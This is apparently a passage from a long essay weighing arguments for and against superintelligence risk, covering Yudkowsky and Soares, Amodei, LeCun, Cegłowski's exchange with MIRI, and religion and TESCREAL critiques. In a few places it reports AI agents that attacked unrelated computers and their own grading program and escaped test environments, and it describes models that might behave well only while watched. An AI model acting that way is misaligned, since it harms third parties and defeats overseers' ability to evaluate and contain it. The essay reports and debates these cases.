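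### The alarmists

Alarmists accept most of what Amodei says about the danger but think he draws the wrong conclusion. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Nobody writes a model's aims into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on its tasks, and the model may then pursue something that only resembled the intended goal during training. They compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

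Engineers usually deal with such surprises by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think that will fail here, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would not let anyone correct it, so the first attempt has to work. In their view, being careful doesn't help if even the most careful company doesn't know how to build one safely, so they want governments to agree to stop development everywhere.

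Their disagreement with Amodei is mostly about whether lessons from weaker models will still apply to much stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn from today's failures and fix the causes. Alarmists reply that a model clever enough to recognize a test may behave well until it no longer has to. The evidence so far can't settle this, since all of it comes from models that people could still catch misbehaving.

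When Amodei put numbers on his proposal, some alarmists were appalled. In November he said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and said that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 when the only safe thing was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85. He supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so the waiting periods would total twelve weeks.

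Amodei called the waiting period "a first small step" and proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The accelerationists

Andreessen's main argument is that people will die if AI is delayed. Amodei takes this seriously too. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

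A rough calculation shows why adherents can disagree about delaying superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more people die, a little under 0.4% of those now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, and thinks a year of safety work would cut it noticeably, should want the delay, while someone who puts it near zero should regard the delay as a disaster.

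Andreessen puts the risk near zero. In a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he called the fear that AI will decide to kill us a category error, because AI is not a living thing that evolution has shaped to fight for survival. This would answer someone who expected machines to have animal instincts, but Bostrom's argument needs only a machine that plans effectively towards some goal. Andreessen would need to show that AI won't plan that way, and the companies he wants to speed up are working hard to build agents that do.

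### Dissent within the industry

Some people as rich or eminent as the adherents reject much of this. Huang opposed Amodei's slowdown, according to The Indian Express. At a Paris technology fair in June 2025, he had complained that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that the safe way to develop a technology is in the open, where others can examine it, as in medicine. This is a serious objection to builders who ask for trust, and Anthropic's redactions strengthen it. It is weaker against alarmists, who don't want Anthropic to build such AI either.

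Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees on technical grounds. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through language models. He argues that these systems learn mostly from text, which leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and touching the world, so they lack a reliable model of how things work and can't plan properly. He also thinks that wanting to dominate others is a trait of social animals and has little to do with intelligence, and that engineers can build machines whose objectives keep them under control.

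Language models can complete week-long software tasks, which is hard to square with the view that they can't plan. But the same models do poorly on work that needs judgment, which suggests that something is still missing. LeCun's confidence about control and the alarmists' despair are both conjectures. He expects engineers to make superhuman machines safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, while Yudkowsky thinks they will get only one try.

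## The critique that the idea is mistaken

LeCun accepts part of the adherents' argument. Other critics think the whole argument is bad, and that clever people accept it partly because they are clever. The best-known version of this criticism is a talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He subtitled the written version, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), "The Idea That Eats Smart People". At the time, AI could win at Go and label photographs but couldn't hold much of a conversation, and the ten years of progress since then have tested some of his objections.

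Cegłowski begins with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the reaction would not sustain itself, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved. An intelligence explosion would also be a runaway reaction, but he thinks we understand minds only about as well as the alchemists understood chemistry.

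He reduces Bostrom's argument to six premises: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, much better minds are possible, computers can get much faster, an artificial mind would run at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. He then parodies the conclusion with a story about a team that builds a robot to tell jokes and leaves it to improve itself over a weekend. On Monday it greets them with a joke so funny that they die laughing, and it later sets off across the galaxy to find other species to amuse.

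MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It praised his summary of Bostrom's argument but corrected the last premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, if feasible, would help a machine achieve many different goals, so a single unambitious machine would refute Cegłowski's version but not Bostrom's.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

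Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, insight into people, fluency or accurate prediction, depending on the context. Without a proper definition, he says, we don't know whether intelligence is a quantity anyone can maximize. He suggests that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might be crippled by despair.

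MIRI replied that a term can be vague without being ambiguous, and that it knew of no place where Bostrom slips from one meaning to another. It also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". People are better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators, yet they never evolved separate brain modules for marine engineering and physics. Some problem-solving abilities must therefore be very general, and a machine might have more of them.

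This seems a fair defense of Bostrom. But Cegłowski's complaint fits public discussion better now than it did in 2016, because Suleyman has used "superintelligence" for a medical program, Zuckerberg for a personal assistant, and Trump for all AI.

Some current sceptics go further and deny that intelligence is a single scale. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social impact at Stanford, compares intelligence to beauty or virtue. He thinks it is a subjective judgment about a range of abilities, some of which nobody can measure. He points out that a machine can pass the bar exam without being competent to practice law.

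LeCun denies that even humans have general intelligence. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that people are specialized and only seem general to themselves. People are terrible at chess, he said, because they can't remember enough possible lines of play. Hassabis replied that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. No finite brain is best at everything, but Hassabis thinks a general one can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was more struck that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

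LeCun and several colleagues have since proposed dropping the term AGI. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they consider the definitions from OpenAI and Hassabis either impossible to measure or inconsistent.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply to the single-scale objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He says the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. We can say this without believing in an essence of strength. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no clear answer, because each might win at different things.

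Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Scores on the verbal and math halves of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.76 for grip strength in people's two hands. GPT-4 also beat its predecessors on both halves, which Alexander attributes to bigger networks with more training data getting better at many things together. He says this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea, but it doesn't show that one will happen.

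One reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, objects that AI models consist of distinct functions, so the concept of intelligence has to be broken up again. A commenter on the post suggests that the amount of computation might play the same role in machines as a general factor of intelligence does in people.

The 2026 tests suggest that machine abilities are less closely correlated than human ones. METR found that models able to finish a week's programming could not design a single useful test of AI. A person who could do the programming would probably manage at least one. The objection to a single scale is therefore valid as a warning against judging machines as we judge people, whose success at one hard task is a good guide to how they would do at others.

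But the objection doesn't refute the idea of superintelligence. If a machine beat the best humans in nearly every field, it would be superior on almost any way of weighting the fields, as Tyson is to the grandmother. Claims like Wang's, that a machine might be "1000x smarter" than us, do require a scale. The danger may not depend on one, since a machine could do great harm even if it were superhuman only at hacking and a few related skills.

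### Intellect without power

Cegłowski also doubts that intellect alone gives a machine much power. Stephen Hawking, he points out, was far cleverer than any cat but couldn't have talked an unwilling one into a carrier. A new AI on a server would likewise have to get what it wanted by talking. Einstein could have forced the cat in, but only with his muscles. Cegłowski's other example is the Australian soldiers who tried to wipe out emus in the 1930s with machine guns mounted on trucks. The emus scattered, and the campaign failed.

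MIRI answered that a machine needs only an internet connection to trade stocks, rent computers or hire staff, and could pay somebody to deal with the cat. People are also easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats. As for the emus, MIRI thinks repeated contests favor the more intelligent side. For example, people first fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control.

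This objection has weakened since the Hugging Face attack, because the attackers were programs without bodies. However, Persuasion notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and that both companies patched the flaws. The attack shows that software can do damage from a server, but not that it could defeat people who are trying hard to stop it. No result so far settles whether it could, and stories about animals don't help much, because each side can choose an animal that suits its conclusion.

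Cegłowski's better argument is that much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to a whole civilization. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he says, they would need centuries to make chips again. MIRI replied that a data center could hold whole villages of Einsteins, and that whatever one of them learned could pass quickly to the rest.

Copying solves the shortage of designers, but the copies would still need a chip factory, with its supplies and electricity. This part of Cegłowski's argument is sound at least as a reason to expect delays, though it doesn't show that machines would depend on human industry forever.

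### What a machine would want

Cegłowski rejects Bostrom's claim that a very intelligent machine could have a very simple goal. He thinks complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paperclips might spend its time writing poems about them. He also thinks it might do very little, and gives the example of a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft.

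MIRI replied that complicated behavior can serve a simple goal. A corporation that tries only to maximize its value still develops an elaborate organization and elaborate plans. If a program ranks its plans by how many paperclips it expects from each, it will choose building a factory over writing a poem. MIRI agreed that engineers might be able to build machines with limited goals. But it thought someone would have to work out how, because companies make money from systems that solve more problems, not from ones that only play World of Warcraft.

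MIRI ended its reply by listing five beliefs, and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that pursue the objectives people give them. This now looks right, since AI companies have put enormous effort into building agents that keep working for hours. Cegłowski's objection about the lazy roommate is therefore much weaker than it was in 2016.

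Kaplan makes a different objection, that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. He expects a superintelligent AI would just sit and wait for instructions. Writing the day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, he uses it as evidence. He says that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told its program to look for advanced ways to break into computers, and that once free, the program finished its task and "dutifully reported its results".

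METR's later findings don't fit this description well, since the agents also attacked unrelated computers and the program that graded them. Kaplan would call such behavior a bug, a failure to carry out what people intended. But adherents worry about this sort of bug in a much more capable system. The blogger dotterrer makes a similar point in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, arguing that we needn't decide whether a chess engine wants to win, since it steers the game towards winning either way.

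A narrower doubt is whether superhuman systems will have lasting goals of their own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for holes in the case for danger. Her outline of that case begins with the claim that such systems will be "goal-directed". One argument for this claim is that goal-directed systems are useful, which the market for agents supports. Another is that a system that is somewhat goal-directed will tend to become more so over time, but nobody has shown that this happens. An agent that works on one task for a week may have no aim that carries over to the next task.

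Some alarmists have also changed their arguments since Cegłowski's talk. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, says the two used to base their arguments on a sudden takeoff and describe a machine's values as a mathematical function that it maximizes. The reviewer thinks they have tried to broaden their view but still seem to think in the old way. Cegłowski's jokes about paperclips work best against the older arguments.

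One of his objections, which he calls the argument from "Slavic pessimism", looks stronger now than it did in 2016. He argues that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of building perfect morals into a machine that keeps rewriting itself, especially if they get only one chance. MIRI agreed that this was a good reason not to try, and proposed machines that had limited tasks and whose makers could correct mistakes. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that AI poses problems nobody can currently solve, but says we can rationally expect solutions to some unsolved problems.

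The break-ins of 2026, in which well-funded companies with skilled staff failed to keep their agents inside test environments, make Cegłowski's pessimism look reasonable. But this is an argument against trying to build superintelligence, not against the possibility of building it. Yudkowsky and Soares now use much the same argument to call for a ban.

### How fast a machine could learn

Human children need years of contact with the world and other people before they can do much. Cegłowski thought an AI would need a childhood too, perhaps a longer one than ours, because cleverer animals take longer to grow up. He joked that people would have to look after it for decades before it could enslave them.

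MIRI replied that machines can pool experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations. MIRI estimated that Britain's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours, so a machine trained on one year of its data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical experience. MIRI also pointed to DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go when it was about two years old and he was 33.

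The prediction that an AI would need a long childhood has done badly. Language models pick up an enormous amount of knowledge in months of training, with nobody raising them. But MIRI's example of AlphaGo is weaker than it looks. MIRI guessed that AlphaGo had played about as many training games as Lee, when DeepMind had made it play tens of millions of games against itself. AlphaGo learned in a short time, but it needed far more games than a person does. That works for Go, where a computer can play a game in moments and can always determine who won, but it would not work for a drug trial, which can't finish before the patients have had time to get better or worse.

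LeCun similarly objects that language models learn mostly from text. "We need the real world," he said in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and his new company hopes to build AI that learns from video how objects behave.

In the same month, Hassabis put human-level AGI five to ten years away. By May he thought it was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. A useful test of his disagreement with LeCun would be whether a robot, or an AI in an office, could learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience, as people do. That would be more informative than higher scores in mathematics and programming, which can't settle the disagreement.

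Cegłowski also doubted that a mind could keep improving itself. He said he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it to become a better neurosurgeon. He argued that trained neural networks are as tangled as brains, and that nobody can improve one without retraining it on more data. MIRI answered that a program could find a faster way to do its calculations, install the change and restart.

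Cegłowski has been roughly right about the method so far, since companies still improve their models mostly by training them further or training new ones. But his conclusion is weaker now that AI does part of that work. Better models can help a company's researchers build still better ones, even if no model ever operates on its own "brain".

Kaplan accepts that AI systems could improve themselves but says that every such process reaches a limit. He could cut the time his browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, then to a tenth of a second, but he could never make it fetch the page before anyone asks for it. By then, though, the browser would be a hundred times as fast. A limit is reassuring only if it is close to where we are now, and Cegłowski admitted that nobody knows how to find out whether it is. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or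 sixty thousand times as smart. No result from 2025 or 2026 has settled the question.

### Curves and surveys

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they disagree about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Sceptics range from people who would draw the trend curves differently to people who think nobody should make such long-range forecasts.

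Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and would we recognize it? How far ahead can anyone forecast technology? Will innovation speed up, stay steady or slow down? They say science can't prove the answers, so AI experts have no special authority on them.

Someone who is 80% sure of the transformationalist answer to each of the three questions, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three. At that level of confidence, the outcome is far from inevitable but much too likely to ignore. Fisher and Severini similarly say that the weaker position is hard, but not impossible, to defend.

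Forecasts of ever-faster progress are more than a century old. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil accepts that the growth of each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he thinks a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

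Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from past growth who is right. Modis's own forecasts are no more reliable. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72% of people, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

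Fisher and Severini probably underestimate how much evidence can tell us about the third question. They imagine a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, which hold up everything that depends on them. They cite economists who found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. If AI adds effort faster than that, progress should speed up, unless it has to wait for something AI can't supply, such as factories.

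METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up is evidence about this, although it covers one company and one kind of progress. The economists' distinction between easy and hard tasks for AI has also held up well. They expected slower gains in work such as management and design, where results are hard to measure, which fits METR's findings on tasks that need judgment.

Fisher and Severini's most specific charge concerns the surveys in Bostrom's book. Bostrom didn't want to rely on Kurzweil's curves, so he asked experts when they expected human-level machines. But only 31% of the people he and his colleague Vincent Müller contacted in the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who thought the subject was silly were less likely to attend or to fill in the form. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys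 mostly collected the opinions of people who already expected a singularity, and made those opinions look like neutral science.

Müller and Bostrom had themselves pointed out that their respondents were self-selected. The criticism is sound, but a biased sample can still give a good forecast. The respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040, and in 2026 that date doesn't look obviously too early. Experts outside these circles have underestimated progress, as Poggio did with machines that describe pictures. MIRI also argues that the case for starting safety research early doesn't depend on superintelligence being close.

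### When to judge an idea by its believers

Cegłowski has a second set of arguments for listeners who find Bostrom's case convincing. He imagines people in strange robes coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You could take what he calls the inside view and examine their evidence. Or you could take the outside view, notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. He thinks the outside view is the safer guide, even if you can't find a mistake in what they tell you.

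He borrows an idea from Scott Alexander, who as a young man read several crackpot histories of the ancient world and believed each in turn. They contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that he was too easy to persuade and should stop trusting his judgment on such things. He later wrote the defense of the intelligence explosion described above, so he evidently doesn't think this rule applies to every strange idea.

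Cegłowski also dislikes how belief in superintelligence looks from the outside. He argues that people who think trillions of future lives are at stake can decide that malaria and poverty don't matter much by comparison. Bostrom's book lists six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation and hacking, and Cegłowski thinks believers in Silicon Valley are working through the list themselves. His favorite example was Altman, who at the time wanted to reinvent cities. He also calls the belief a religion, a comparison that other critics have developed much further.

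MIRI replied that such arguments work just as well against true ideas, since a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to laugh at as one who says it is 5. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but those who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason were wrong too. MIRI accepted that strange robes are a reason for suspicion, but said that once you have heard the argument, its quality matters much more than who is making it.

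Which side is right depends partly on how well you can spot false claims, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 1% of strange and alarming claims are true, that a true one persuades you 90% of the time, and that a false one persuades you 30% of the time. Among 10,000 such claims, 90 true ones and 2,970 false ones will persuade you, so a claim that persuades you has only about a 3% chance of being true. If you check claims well enough that false ones persuade you only 1% of the time, that chance rises to about 48%.

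The outside view is therefore legitimate for people who can't check an argument well, if they compare it with the right things. Cegłowski compares superintelligence with UFO cults, but his opening example was also a frightening idea about the end of the world, and it deserved attention. The physicists settled it with a calculation. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence yet, so both views leave a lot of uncertainty.

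A belief's effect on the people who hold it is little evidence of whether it is true. MIRI notes that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by asking whether they liked Leo Szilard's personality. But that effect is a good reason to care who is in charge, and the writer Cal Newport used it this way in September 2026, the day after Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether it is possible. He thinks the belief makes companies reckless anyway, because people who expect to decide humanity's fate worry less about smaller kinds of damage.

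Newport's evidence is the Hugging Face attack. He compares OpenAI's tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He admits that OpenAI may also have wanted good results before going public, so the attack doesn't prove that the belief was to blame. One of his readers objected that models had gone from below 2% to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles within the year, which makes Newport's confidence that superintelligence is many discoveries away look premature. The models scored lower with standard software, but even that was a huge improvement. If Newport is wrong about what the companies can build, their recklessness is an even bigger problem.

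## The critique that it is a religion or an ideology

Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a religion as one more reason to distrust it. Scholars of religion had already been making the comparison for years, with more care and less scorn. They say that stories about superintelligent machines have much the same structure as older stories about the end of the world. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the desire to build such machines comes from seven related ideologies that grew out of the eugenics movement. Critics often treat the claims about resemblance and origins as one, but the two rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

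### The resemblance

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both titled "Apocalyptic AI". He set popular books by roboticists and inventors, above all Moravec and Kurzweil, beside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, and found four features in both. Both sets of writers divide the world into good and bad forces, feel alienated from the world as it is, expect a perfect new one to replace it soon, and expect people to receive new bodies to live in it. In the ancient texts, God gives the faithful glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil find flesh slow, forgetful and mortal, and look forward to moving human minds into machines.

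The modern authors have no God to guarantee a happy ending, but Geraci thought evolution filled that role, because they describe technological progress as the next stage of a natural process that nobody can stop. This fits Kurzweil, who treats acceleration as a law, but it fits Bostrom badly, since he wrote a book in the hope that people could still change what happens. Geraci also worked mainly from popular books, whose authors have good reason to make large promises. He showed that some prominent technologists wrote like prophets, but not that everyone who believes in superintelligence thinks like one.

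The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and people interested in the singularity, and found both hope and despair about the same expected event. One of her cases is "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. He suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, because fear of punishment would make people build it sooner. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for years.

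Singler compares the basilisk argument with Pascal's wager, which holds that people unsure whether God exists should believe because the possible reward is infinite. Both arguments use a being whose existence is uncertain as a reason to act now. But most LessWrong readers who discussed the basilisk thought the argument failed, and Yudkowsky later denied ever accepting it. The episode is therefore better evidence of how such a community can frighten some of its members than of what its members believe.

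Singler also collected posts by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm" when a website promoted their work. Most were probably joking, but they used religious language for a powerful system whose workings they couldn't see. *ASI as the New God* (2024) turns this observation into a warning that secrecy encourages people to credit AI with divine qualities, and recommends openness. That worry is reasonable for the public, but secrecy doesn't explain the beliefs of the tech elite, who know better than most people how the systems work.

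The Irish writer Mark O'Connell approached the subject as a reporter in *To Be a Machine* (2017). He visited a warehouse of frozen bodies in Arizona, met people who had put electronics under their skin, and travelled with a transhumanist presidential candidate in a coffin-shaped bus. He found much of it absurd, but he took the fear of death behind it seriously.

O'Connell returned to the subject in The Irish Times in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. He called the alarmists he had met "the Cassandras of Silicon Valley" and admitted that their ideas were no longer fringe, but he found them no more believable than he had ten years earlier. He now reads the machine apocalypse as a metaphor for capitalism. He suggests that a company that pursues market dominance and treats human lives as raw material is already a kind of paperclip maximizer.

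Geraci reads talk about machines as theology, and O'Connell reads it as economics. Both readings are illuminating, but Coxon and Hubinger said they expected AI might literally kill people. A critic who claims that a fear really stands for something else must first give some reason not to take it literally. O'Connell gives little reason, and he grants that AI has become far more powerful and mentions recent attempts to use Anthropic's chatbot to make biological weapons.

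### What adherents have written themselves

Some of the religious features, such as a coming end, appear in adherents' own writing, and critics have supplied others. Vinge wrote that soon after the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended". Kurzweil named 2045, and Yudkowsky once predicted 2025, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to Gebru and Torres's work. Religious groups have also set dates and then had to revise them. However, adherents of superintelligence can point to something measurable in the meantime, such as the length of task a model can finish, and Vinge said what would prove him wrong.

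The texts also present a choice between salvation and ruin. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, wrote of "a cosmic rescue mission to promote paradise engineering throughout the universe". Kurzweil promised an end to illness, and Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But people can arrive at these extremes without a religious temperament, because if a machine could outthink everybody, its effects would probably be very good or very bad. The pattern is a sign of religious thinking only if the premises don't already lead to it.

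The hope of immortality is the most literal resemblance to religion. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", expects people to copy their minds into computers and live indefinitely. He writes that science will deliver "most of the promises of religions". Torres reports in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Bostrom has arranged for a company to freeze his body after death. Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for later copying, by a procedure that would kill the customer. He also put $180 million into a company that tries to lengthen life. These hopes of escaping death are real, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on them.

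Most talk of a machine god is metaphor. Musk said that people building AI were "summoning the demon", and Hogarth wrote a newspaper essay in 2023 against the race to "God-like AI". An exception was the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who proposed actual worship and registered a church, Way of the Future, to promote a godhead based on AI. The church held no regular meetings, and he closed it after a few years.

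The comparison to an elect, a chosen few who know the truth, comes mainly from critics. Torres notes that many members of these movements think they are saving the world, and quotes the philosopher William MacAskill advising people who want to do so to skip charity work and "go work on Wall Street". This shows a high opinion of one's own importance, but the elect of Christian doctrine are the people God will save while others perish, whereas Yudkowsky expects the people who understand the danger to die along with everyone else.

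Torres goes further than Geraci, saying that some twentieth-century atheists missed the hope that religion gives and invented "a new, secular religion" with a heaven people would build themselves. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds this definition of religion much too loose. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and if that makes a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This reply works against a definition based on hope and purpose, but it is less effective against Geraci, who named specific beliefs that most charities don't hold, such as the belief that people will get new bodies. Torres also has direct evidence in one case. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, wrote a book called *Religion Without Revelation* and openly wanted a replacement for the old faiths.

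### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel complicates this critique because he discusses technology in openly Christian terms. In *Political Theology*, a February 2024 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that people who list existential risks, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, should add "a one-world totalitarian government", which he found at least as frightening. He said Christians are supposed to worry about both Armageddon, the final battle, and the Antichrist, a false savior who rules the world before the end. Perhaps, he added, they should worry more about the Antichrist because he comes first.

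In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist to a private audience in San Francisco. The organizers wanted the lectures kept off the record, but recordings reached the Washington Post and the Guardian. Thiel said people in the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel had helped to fund.

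Thiel had explained the reasoning that June to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. Novelists who wrote about the Antichrist could never say how one man takes over the world, so they had him give hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks modern technology provides the missing explanation. If someone talks about Armageddon constantly, frightened people will accept a world government to prevent it.

Thiel's argument has a good version that doesn't need the Bible. An authority able to stop AI everywhere would have to watch every large data center on Earth and punish anyone who broke the rules, and people might find it hard to remove. Alarmists need to answer this argument. They could say that international inspectors have watched nuclear plants for decades without becoming a world government, although computing is much more widespread. The theology makes Thiel's argument worse. The Antichrist deceives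 people by seeming good, so anyone who accepts the theology can treat a reasonable safety proposal as evidence against the person who made it.

Thiel also differs from the writers Geraci described, who repeat a Christian pattern without professing Christianity. Thiel, who grew up Lutheran, professes it and uses it to attack the alarmists. He told Cowen that fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously, but that the apocalyptic dangers of our time have "a purely human source" and that God isn't really orchestrating them. He also compared the rationalists to Calvinists, who believe that sin has corrupted human reason. Rationalists claim to be rational, he said, but privately think the mind is "spaghetti code" that can at best become a little "less wrong", a joke about the name of their forum. The comparison to religion may be too easy to make, since Thiel applies it to Yudkowsky as readily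 as other critics apply it to Thiel.

### Seven ideologies and one acronym

Gebru and Torres began working together in late 2022, when Gebru wanted to write about the influence of eugenics on the push for AGI. Torres had once belonged to the longtermist movement and knew its literature well. Their paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, examines why so many people in AI treat building AGI as an obvious goal. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, press investigations of projects and funding, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism.

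The name comes from the initials of seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they appeared.

| Ideology | What its adherents hold | A source Gebru and Torres cite |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay on the subject |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should expand without limit, preferably through free markets | Max More's "The Extropian Principles" (1998) |
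| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will soon transform history | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and should use that skill on AI above all | LessWrong's welcome page (2019) |
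| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can, by evidence and calculation | Former member Carla Cremer's account of the movement (2023) |
| Longtermism | The far future matters most | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) |

Jaiswal lists four reasons for treating these ideologies as one bundle. They share ancestors and members. Their adherents imagine both a utopia and an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres find the prejudices of the old eugenicists throughout the communities. And the bundle has great influence in the technology industry, where billionaires have paid for much of it.

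There is strong evidence that the ideologies share members. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who joined the Extropians' email list, writes about the singularity, influenced the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have spread until the boundaries between them are no longer visible. The acronym started as a way to avoid listing all seven ideologies when discussing people like Bostrom.

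The list may contain fewer than seven separate things, however. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for Extropianism. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a long reply to critics, Torres calls cosmism nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermists give a fuller ethical argument, and describes Extropianism as mostly defunct. The bundle then looks more like two groups, the transhumanists and the effective altruists, with rationalists linking them. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, Gebru herself remarks that the last part of the acronym, which contains rationalism and effective altruism, doesn't have to be transhumanist. But she thought all the movements on the list shared a habit of trying to maximize some total of value.

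### The descent from eugenics

Eugenics is the project of improving human heredity by influencing who has children. In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton wrote that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce "a highly-gifted race of men", and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics". California put the idea into practice from 1909 to 1979, sterilizing people whom officials considered unfit, and Nazi Germany used the state's program as a model.

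Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date a second wave to the late twentieth century, when genetic engineering offered a way to change human traits within a single generation. Its supporters rejected state coercion and wanted parents and individuals to choose, which is why philosophers call it "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

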